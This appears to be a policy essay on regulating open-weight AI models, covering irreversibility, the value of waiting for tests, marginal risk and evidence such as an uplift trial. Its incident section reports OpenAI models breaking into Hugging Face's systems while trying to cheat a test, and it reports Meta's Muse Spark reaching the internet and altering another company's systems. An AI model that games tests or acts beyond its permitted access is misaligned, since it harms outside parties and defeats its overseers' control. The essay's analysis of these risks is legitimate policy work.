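In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays out of conviction, while bootleggers gained from the same laws. A company can support a law out of conviction and also gain from it. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Health campaigners supported it too, but competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. The limits could both reduce smoking and protect Marlboro.

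Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would privilege closed ones. Suppose Anthropic proposed that every highly capable model must pass a misuse test before release, in the form an attacker could use. Testers would examine closed models with their filters in place and open models after training away their refusals. Open models would fail more often, which would help Anthropic, but the rule would be treating them differently because of a real difference in risk.

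Officials should count the lost competition as part of the rule's burden, C, and compare the rule with a less burdensome version, rather than reject it because Anthropic would gain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and that the rule would then prevent 100 units of damage. Its burden is 10 units, partly because it requires each developer to maintain its own large testing team, which small companies cannot afford. The expected benefit is 20 units, so the rule is worth having. But suppose a government institute could run the tests instead, preventing 95 units of damage at a burden of 5. The expected net benefit rises from 10 units to 14 (0.2 × 95 − 5). Requiring an in-house team adds 5 units of burden and only one unit of expected safety, so that part of the rule mostly protects large developers from competition.

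Anthropic's reaction to the cheaper version of the rule would be informative. A company that wants safety should accept a change that removes its advantage and keeps nearly all the protection, or explain what danger the change would let through. Officials could also ask for internal documents that forecast the rule's effect on competitors, and for the results of a trial run of the test on Anthropic's own models. If its models could never fail, the test may have been designed around them. After the rule takes effect, regulators could check whether the models that failed had dangerous abilities or mostly failed on paperwork.

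In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi, who had not yet studied the full text of the FRONTIER Act, wrote that its complete licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. On that reading, most of the burden would fall on the large closed developers, yet an early critic called the bill awful because a regulator could later move the thresholds. That is a claim about future officials, but readers can partly check it by looking in the bill for who may change the thresholds, within what limits, and whether a court can review the change. thezvi replied that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that officials will never restrict an open model. He is right about the logic, but Congress could still make the thresholds hard to lower without evidence of danger.

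### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Closed developers have asked for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that each developer that uses it releases capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

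Developers who say they need protection from antitrust law would benefit from getting it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Lawfare suggests that fear of it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's published models in a joint exercise in 2025. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns, and that the antitrust agencies made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidance on collaboration. Officials could ask to see the legal advice, and ask whether the developers had used the Justice Department's existing procedure for getting its view on a planned collaboration. A developer that had not used it would have a weaker case for a new law.

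Some kinds of cooperation would threaten competition more than others. Developers who share technical signs of fake accounts reveal little about their prices or plans. An agreement to pause development could prevent an accident, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to delay their products. A safe harbour would need to specify which kinds of cooperation it covers and exclude discussions of prices and customers.

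The open releases would compensate the public only if buyers wanted the models. The Manhattan Institute admits that each model would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the developer's intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. Developers would have an incentive to release the weakest model the rules allowed. An official could judge the bargain by measures the House committees lacked, such as how much companies spend on the released models and how much it costs to complete a task with them.

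## What makes a risk irreversible

If closed developers accepted the Manhattan Institute's bargain, the models they published would stay public even if Congress later repealed the safe harbour. Both sides of the 2026 dispute call steps like this irreversible, but people use "irreversible" to mean three different things, and proving one does not prove another.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

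An irrevocable release is one that the developer cannot withdraw, whether or not it does harm. An irreversible harm is damage that cannot be undone, or can be undone only at prohibitive cost or delay. A persistent policy effect is one that remains after a government reverses the decision that caused it.

An open-weight release can be irrevocable without causing lasting harm. For example, the developer of a small open-weight model that corrects spelling has no reason to recall it, even though recalling it is as impossible as recalling Moonshot's Kimi K3.

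Closed models can cause irreversible harm. If a criminal uses one to steal a clinic's psychiatric records and posts them online, the developer can close the criminal's account or switch off the model, but the records stay public. Closed models have also harmed outsiders by accident. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a misconfiguration by the testing company, and then altered another company's internal systems. That harm may have been reversible if the company could repair the changes.

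A policy can have lasting effects even if nobody releases a model or suffers an attack. Suppose Congress bans large open-weight models and repeals the ban three years later. By then the American companies that made them may have shut down, their engineers may have taken other jobs, and their customers may have rebuilt their products around closed services.

Leaving models alone can have persistent effects too. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) argues that China is giving model weights away to sell the products around them and profit from the dependence, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. These figures show wide use, but whether the dependence would last depends on how hard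 it is to switch. A company that uses Qwen without modifying it could replace it fairly easily, while one that has trained it further on its own data would have to repeat that work.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was reversible in the narrow sense that Anthropic restored the model after nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The loss of trust may last longer. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products. Anthropic's records of which foreign customers left in June and later returned would help test whether the loss of trust lasted.

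### The argument in five premises

The argument that releasing an open-weight model is an irreversible risk needs four premises besides the premise that nobody can recall the weights, and each of the four needs its own kind of evidence. People who make the argument often mention only that the weights can't be recalled.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can recall the weights | Almost none, since both sides accept it |
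| 2. Nobody can rely on the safeguards once others hold the weights | Confidential tests of the model concerned |
| 3. The model adds a dangerous ability | Comparison with the models and tools people already have |
| 4. Defences cannot adapt in time | How long attackers and defenders each need |
| 5. The resulting harm is lasting | Records of recovery from similar harm |

Many people besides Amodei and the companies that signed the open letter agree that nobody can recall released weights. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal and supports open weights, calls release "effectively irreversible" in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. But releasing a model that corrects spelling is equally irreversible, so irreversibility cannot help a regulator tell a dangerous release from a harmless one.

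Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger rather than move access to another country. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or comparable damage to society, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm that much easier, though he thought one eventually would.

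These are the right questions, and the point about moving access elsewhere corresponds to e in the error-cost formula, the share of the damage that a restriction would prevent. The demand for clear evidence is harder to defend, because if the harm is mass casualties, the formula may justify acting at a probability far below what most people would call clear.

Whether defences can adapt in time depends on how long defenders need compared with attackers. Amodei fears that with biological weapons, defenders would need far longer. In software, this varies by target. A browser maker can send a fix to most users within days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years without updating it.

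Defenders also get some warning, because open models have so far trailed closed ones. National Law Review reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, defenders may therefore have about six to eight months before an open model has it too. That would be long enough for a three-month programme of repairs, but not for a vaccine that takes three years.

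Whether a harm is irreversible depends on what would count as undoing it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, if what can be done is not enough, or if outsiders cannot tell whether it is enough. If a company loses its files to ransomware and restores them from backups, the harm is reversible even though the company never gets the lost week back, whereas the harm is irreversible if a patient dies because a hospital's systems were down. An advocate who calls a harm irreversible should therefore say what would have to be restored, how long that would take and what it would cost.

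Suppose officials are sure that nobody can recall the weights or rely on the safeguards. They see a 50% chance that the model adds a dangerous ability, a 50% chance that defences fail to adapt if it does, and a 50% chance that the harm is lasting if they fail. The probability that all five premises hold is then 12.5%. More evidence that the weights cannot be recalled would not change that figure, but a test showing that the model adds no dangerous ability would reduce it to zero.

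Even if all five premises are true, harm occurs only if someone uses the ability or the model does damage by itself. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, tries to account for this step. He estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people.

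An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the estimate depends on the increase being about three times as large or on some pandemics being much deadlier. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people would attempt such an attack, a number that no test of a model can measure.

He nevertheless thinks that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm, because open weights help outside researchers work on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which he considers a larger danger. He does not campaign for release, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. Many people would weigh the two risks differently, but someone can consistently accept that a release could cause irreversible harm and still favour it. Showing that a harm is irreversible therefore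 does not replace estimating the harms and benefits of release.

### The value of waiting

The error-cost formula assumes that the regulator decides once, today. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined what changes if the decision can wait, using the choice of whether to develop wild land. Clearing a forest now rules out preserving it later, while keeping it leaves both choices open. If people will know more about the forest's value next year, keeping it for a year is worth more than an average of today's estimates would suggest. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

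The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose releasing it would bring a benefit of 10 but has an 8% chance of also causing a harm of 100, and waiting for a test would mean a loss of 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 2 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.92 × 10 − 1 | 8.2 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the dangerous cases | 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 − 1 | 4.6 |
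| Wait for an uninformative test, then release | 10 − 0.08 × 100 − 1 | 1 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

With a perfect test, the developer releases the model in the 92% of cases where it is harmless and withholds it in the other 8%. With a test that detects only half the dangerous cases, the developer releases the model in 96% of all cases, including the 4% where it is dangerous but the test misses it. The table assumes that neither test flags a harmless model as dangerous.

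A permanent restriction would forgo a benefit of 10 to prevent a harm of 100, so it is justified only if the probability of harm is above 10%. An official who could only ban or allow the model should therefore allow it if that probability is 8%. Waiting for the result of either informative test is better than banning or allowing the model without it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the gain as the difference between two averages:

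value of information = E[max(release, withhold)] − max(E[release], E[withhold]).

E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected value when the official learns the truth before choosing, which is 0.92 × 10 = 9.2. The second term is the expected value of the better choice when the official chooses without knowing the truth, which is 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 7.2, and a delay that loses more than this is not worthwhile. The difference can never be negative, because an official who learns something useless can still make the original choice.

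Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something. In this example, a test has to catch at least 14% of dangerous cases to justify the delay, and more if it also gives false alarms. If the test that catches half the dangerous cases also flagged more than about 28% of harmless models as dangerous, releasing at once would be better.

The decision-maker must also be willing to act on the result. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service before releasing the weights, and the British and American institutes published their assessment in between. This could have worked as a staged release, but Moonshot had already announced the date for releasing the weights. If no result would have changed its plans, the assessment had no value for that decision, though it could still help defenders prepare.

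The argument also gives little support to a permanent ban. In the example, never releasing the model is worth less than waiting for a useless test and then releasing it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on the same theory, concludes that waiting is always better than committing to preserve a forest forever, as long as development might turn out to be the better use of the land. An official who relies on the value of waiting should therefore name the test, the date by which it will finish and the result that would allow release.

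For a closed model, the calculation can favour immediate release. Suppose the developer would notice the damage and switch the model off after a tenth of the harm had occurred, losing the whole benefit. Releasing now would be worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 10, or 8.4, slightly more than waiting for a perfect test. This result holds only if someone notices in time and the harm done before the shutdown isn't permanent.

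Advance testing is usually worth more for open models than for closed ones of similar ability, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, though he cannot be certain because the programme's terms are secret. If he is right, the government is reviewing only the models that developers could still withdraw.

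Waiting is not always worthwhile. If the chance of harm in the example were 0.5% instead of 8%, releasing now would be worth 9.5 and waiting for a perfect test 8.95. The two options are equal when the chance of harm is about 1.1%, so a rule that delayed every open model would waste time on most of them. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which allowing for the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

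### If a rival releases an equal model

These figures assume that nobody else releases a similar model during the test. If a rival releases an equally capable model that is dangerous if and only if the first one is, any harm will happen whatever the first developer does. Society then gets the value of an immediate release, which is 2, minus the 1 lost to delay. In that case, even the most accurate test is worth no more than an uninformative one, at least for deciding whether to release.

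If the rival will do this with probability r, waiting for a perfect test is worth

(1 − r) × 8.2 + r × 1.

This is more than 2 as long as r is below about 86%, or below about 72% for the test that catches half the dangerous cases. The prospect of someone else releasing first is therefore a strong argument against waiting only if it is nearly certain.

Lawfare reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised its borderless access on 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. But GLM-5.2 was not equal to Fable 5, given CAISI's comparison of it with an American model six months older. Zhipu could not have built the model overnight, so it would probably have released it even without the order.

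Developers have an interest in exaggerating r, the chance that a rival will publish a comparable model. If two companies each say that the other is about to publish, both may publish, and each will claim to have been right. A regulator can ask for evidence that the rival has finished training a comparable model and has published the weights of its best models before. An American regulator can delay both companies if both are American, but it cannot delay a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

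### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, turned the economists' result into a legal principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The price is the cost of keeping things as they are until better information arrives. In the example, that price is 1, and the official should pay up to 7.2.

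Sunstein proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. As Fisher notes, the value of waiting does not depend on disliking risk, so it applies even to an official who cares only about averages. Special precautions against catastrophe go further if they give a disaster more weight than its probability and size alone would give it. If officials counted the harm of 100 as 150, an untested release would be worth −2 instead of 2, and they should prefer no release. How much extra weight to give a disaster is a value judgement that evidence about a model cannot settle.

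An irreversible harm can be small, such as the leak of one person's photographs, and a country can partly recover from a catastrophe such as a long power failure. If an advocate describes a model's risks as both catastrophic and irreversible, officials should ask for evidence of both size and permanence.

Precaution can have irreversible costs too, as Sunstein accepts. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may waste unrecoverable money and waiting allows irreversible warming. Delaying an open model might bankrupt its developer. If the chance of this were one in ten, waiting for a perfect test would still be better than releasing now unless the developer's survival was worth more than 62 (6.2 / 0.1), six times the benefit of the model itself. Its survival could be worth that much if its later models would matter a great deal. Evidence of the bankruptcy risk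 would include the company's cash reserves, its contracts and what happened to other companies after similar delays.

The form of a restriction affects how long its consequences last. The Atlantic Council, responding to the Fable 5 order, wants Congress to legislate because presidents can undo executive measures as easily as they make them. That is a good reason to legislate a procedure for restricting models, since developers need to know what to expect, but a poor reason to write the restrictions themselves into permanent law. While the evidence is still changing, officials should prefer restrictions that expire unless renewed.

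### Irreparable injury in American courts

Judges often have to decide whether to stop an activity before they know who is right. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case, environmental groups asked for limits on Navy sonar training off southern California because they said it seriously injured marine mammals. The waters there have at least 37 species of them. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented sonar injury to a marine mammal.

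The groups wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. A lower court had accepted a possibility of irreparable injury as enough. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the Supreme Court called this too lenient and required that irreparable injury be likely without the order. The applicant must also be likely to win the case, and the judge must consider the hardship to each side and the public interest. In the Court's view, the public interest in realistic naval training would have outweighed even a proven injury to the animals.

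A court applying this rule to the example would not stop the release, because an 8% chance of harm is not "likely" in any ordinary sense, even though waiting for a good test is clearly worthwhile. *Winter* limits what a party can get from a judge before proving its case, and judges have reason to be strict about that, but it does not bind Congress or an agency that a statute allows to act on a lower probability.

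The ruling is still a useful check on advocacy because it requires separate proof that an injury is permanent and that it is likely. It applies to both sides, so a start-up that asked a court to suspend a ban on open models would also have to show that it was likely to suffer irreparable injury. Judges usually do not count lost money as irreparable, because it can be repaid later, but they may count the destruction of a business. Nvidia's co-signatories would therefore have to show more than higher bills.

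### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to gain time in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing English. In February OpenAI announced it but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI first published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

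None of these releases could be reversed, but the early ones put less at risk. The time between releases let OpenAI and outside researchers study how people used the smaller versions and test software for detecting machine-written text. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August, two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own version, the same size as OpenAI's full model and trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI held back its full model for more than two months longer, though the delay could no longer offer much protection.

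A single harmless outcome is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was right to wait. If the chance of harm had been 8%, a delay would end with a harmless model 92% of the time, so critics were wrong to treat the outcome as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The outcome doesn't vindicate OpenAI either, since nobody found a danger that the delay had prevented. The early stages also provided limited evidence, because a model a twelfth of the size might be too weak to attract criminals who would use the full one.

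*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a related argument about all open models, that nobody should mistake the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. This is slightly too strong, because a year without a catastrophe should lower the estimated danger a little, just as an unsuccessful search for hidden triggers does even if it would miss most of them. A year without a catastrophe is weaker evidence about next year's more capable models.

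One proposal is a tiered system in which developers openly release a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Buytaert would put it on the government. Releasing a model in stages narrows the difference because it produces evidence before the final, irreversible step, regardless of who carries the burden.

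OpenAI sold access to GPT-2's successor instead of publishing its weights. Its next open language model, gpt-oss, came in August 2025, and AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved it partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models. Experience with a closed model can help a developer judge whether to publish a similar one. Meta could use this approach in 2026. According to MacCarthy, it plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems. He argues that Muse Spark 1.2 should go through the same tests as its predecessor. The earlier incident strengthens his argument because testers can look for that specific failure while Meta can still withhold the weights.

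### Control after publication

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, but other people still have some control. Khawam (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy writes that American law can reach the repositories from which people download models, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies on whose servers they run them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He admits that it cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation.

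MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw guns and stolen credit card data even though some criminals still get them. The comparison supports banning a dangerous model if making it hard to find would deter many potential attackers. It is weaker if the worry is a few determined people, who would need only one copy. An earlier article in Just Security also predicted that export controls on open models would be porous, and recommended deciding how to release each model according to its risks.

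Cloud companies have more control over the use of large models than small ones. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Anyone who wants to run it at a useful speed has to rent or own expensive servers. A small model can run on a laptop, so cloud companies will lose some of their control if smaller models acquire the same abilities. Investigators' records of past attacks could show how often the attackers rented servers from American companies.

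Licences are a weaker control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used one of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which its licence forbade. A developer can sue someone who breaks a licence, but this is of little use against a foreign army or an anonymous criminal.

Companies that build products on open models still decide what data a model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and whether someone can reverse them, as Buytaert explains on dri.es. These choices can keep an honest company's software from deleting the company's database, but they don't stop an attacker, who can set the same controls to cause harm.

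An irrevocable release of a model's weights need not lead to irreversible harm, because other people can still intervene before the harm occurs. AI Frontiers lists banks that block suspicious payments, security companies that repair flaws, and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk from models that only help amateurs, though not from models that could help develop new weapons. A regulator can add defences like these after the weights are public.

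## Evidence that a release adds risk

How much those defences must do depends on how much danger the release adds. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. If criminals would do 100 units of damage a year without a model and 108 with it, the marginal risk is 8 units a year. Blaming the model for all 108 overstates its effect, but the fact that criminals would do damage anyway doesn't show that the model adds none.

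The risk a release adds depends only partly on uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with their other means. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack and 2% succeed with the tools they have. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the uplift is 1.5 times and the model adds ten successful attacks a year. With only ten attempts a year, the same uplift would add one successful attack in ten years. The number of successful attacks also rises if the model leads more people to try, and falls if defenders improve.

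### Six steps, applied to Kimi K3

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from a method that security specialists use to analyse threats to computer systems. Its 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, which have an interest in open models. The method doesn't seem to favour open models, however, since the paper concludes that open image models pose considerable marginal risk.

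The analyst starts by naming the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For Kimi K3, one plausible threat is a criminal group that has a foothold in a small company's network and wants to use the model to take over the rest. The group would need to rent or own powerful servers. An intelligence service attacking a power grid has different resources, so that threat needs its own analysis. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump several cyber threats together.

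The next step is to describe the risk that exists without the model. Criminals have long had tools that automatically search software for flaws and free tools, such as Metasploit, that help exploit them. By July 2026 they could also download GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model.

The analyst then lists the existing defences. Many companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report flaws. A small clinic may do neither. Nobody was defending the simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked, so the result is more relevant to such a clinic than to a bank.

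Kimi K3 got further through the network attack than GLM-5.2 and completed it once in ten attempts. This shows greater ability, but not how much risk the release adds, because the British and American institutes did not measure how often a criminal working with GLM-5.2 would have finished the same attack. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws, and they judged the marginal risk to be low. The reported use of a DeepSeek-powered tool against South Korean financial institutions suggests that criminals have since adopted open models, though not necessarily to find flaws.

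The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. A company can run Kimi K3 against its own network and fix the flaws it finds, but the companies with the weakest networks are the least likely to do this.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and would invest in using them. In 2026 this was true of the selected defenders who had Mythos Preview, but most clinics were not among them. For Kimi K3, the six steps support the claim that it made attacks on undefended networks somewhat easier than GLM-5.2 did, but they don't show how many more attacks to expect.

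Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. None of those six could show by itself that open models had added risk, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong. The evidence was much clearer for sexual images made without a person's consent. People had adapted open image models to depict specific individuals, non-experts could then use the adapted models on a phone or laptop, and there were documented victims.

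The framework is not enough to decide whether to allow a release, because it has no step for weighing benefits against risks. It also covers only threats that people have already identified, and Kapoor and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

### Choosing the comparison

Kimi K3 adds a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI. It once completed, without help, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Comparing it with a world without AI is useful for deciding how much a country should spend on network security. The same comparison exaggerates the case for banning Kimi K3, because the other models would still exist after a ban.

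Closed models make a better comparison only if testers measure what a criminal can get from them. The joint assessment did not measure this, because it tested the American models with their safeguards off. Suppose a closed model completes an attack 60% of the time, but its filters and account bans stop 95% of criminal attempts. A criminal then succeeds 3% of the time, and an open model that succeeds 10% of the time adds risk even though it is much weaker. If the safeguards stopped only half the attempts, criminals would already succeed 30% of the time with the closed model, and the open one would add little. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without testing its safeguards.

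The case for a ban is weakest when the comparison is with open models already on the internet. GLM-5.2 also did not refuse to build exploits, and CAISI had found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Kimi K3's weak safeguards therefore added little to the danger. Most of the danger it did add came from its greater ability, which The Decoder called a new benchmark among open-weight models.

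An official deciding about a single release should compare it with the best alternative available to the attacker in question. For many criminals in July 2026, that was probably GLM-5.2 or a closed model whose safeguards they knew how to evade. The best alternative can change quickly. By September, people could download GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits in 12% of its attempts on the benchmark where Kimi K3 had built none. After that, blocking Kimi K3 would have done little to keep that ability from attackers.

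A release may just bring forward a danger that would have come anyway. If the release adds 4 units of damage a month and someone else would have published an equal model two months later, its marginal risk is 8 units.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models against a baseline. It adds that a comparison made on release day cannot show how much harm will follow, because other people may later train the model further and weaken its safeguards. It proposes defining in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation.

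### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest on whether a release adds risk.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Which threats deserve a test | Whether the experts are right |
| Benchmarks | That a model can do certain tasks | Whether people could use that ability |
| Tests adapted to open weights | What a model can do after someone removes its safeguards and retrains it | How many people would do so |
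| Controlled trials with people | Whether access to a model makes people succeed more often | Effects of newer models or on more skilled users |
| Incident records | That someone did real damage, and how | Whether they would have failed without the model |

The order is only approximate, since a careful benchmark is better evidence than a badly run trial. Incident records come too late to prevent the first harm, and they often do not identify the model. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a closed one with its safeguards defeated. Days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in, which happened while they were trying to cheat in a test.

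OpenAI's security team had noticed the activity internally. If the attacker had been running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, no developer would have had records of it. Incident records therefore probably understate the role of open models, and a short list of known cases is weak evidence that their role is small.

AI may also contribute less to an incident than the headlines suggest. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that the new elements of the July attack were its speed and autonomy. The attack relied heavily on exposed credentials, and SANS recommended mostly familiar remedies, such as isolating the systems that run outside code and giving each account as few permissions as possible. An attack that ordinary precautions would have stopped adds risk mainly for organisations that don't take them.

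### Tests adapted to open weights

A test of a downloadable model should cover what others could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested this by training the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then comparing it with other open and closed models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

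OpenAI reported that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching it. Wallace and colleagues also found that it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The study thus used two of the baselines that matter. The failure to reach "High" is more informative than most such results because OpenAI tried to get the best performance out of the model.

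OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, ran the tests itself, and defined the "High" capability threshold. An outside check helps with OpenAI's interest in the release and its role as tester. METR (2025) reviewed the method, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. No test in 2025 could rule out that somebody would later find a better way to train the same weights.

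Few developers test their open models in ways that account for the release of the weights. In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practice suits closed models and misses risk factors specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches and review 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

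The reviewers set the criteria themselves, and most of these developers had no chance to read them before releasing their models. Failing to meet the criteria is not evidence that a developer's model is dangerous. But it does mean that for most open models, officials cannot rely on the developer to have asked the right question, and somebody else will have to run the test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

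*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people in practice. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet only. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

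The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The model group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached that stage.

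Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to answer its main question reliably. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. If officials had thought it equally likely that models double the odds or make no difference, a non-significant result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The slightly lower completion rate in the model group lowers it a little further.

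The trial is even less conclusive about the models of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and developers have released much stronger models since. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI models. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial was easier than doing the whole job alone.

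The trial is more useful as a check on weaker kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks and expert forecasts. Leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group would finish, against 12% of the internet group. The forecast for the model group was about five times too high. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they often needed to see something done.

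The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the study's advisory board. The Forum's members could gain from a reassuring result. Their interest is unlikely to have affected the main figures, because the main measure was registered in advance and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in. To assess current models, officials need a trial that uses those models, with better-trained users and enough participants to detect an effect worth worrying about.

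### How far open models trail closed ones

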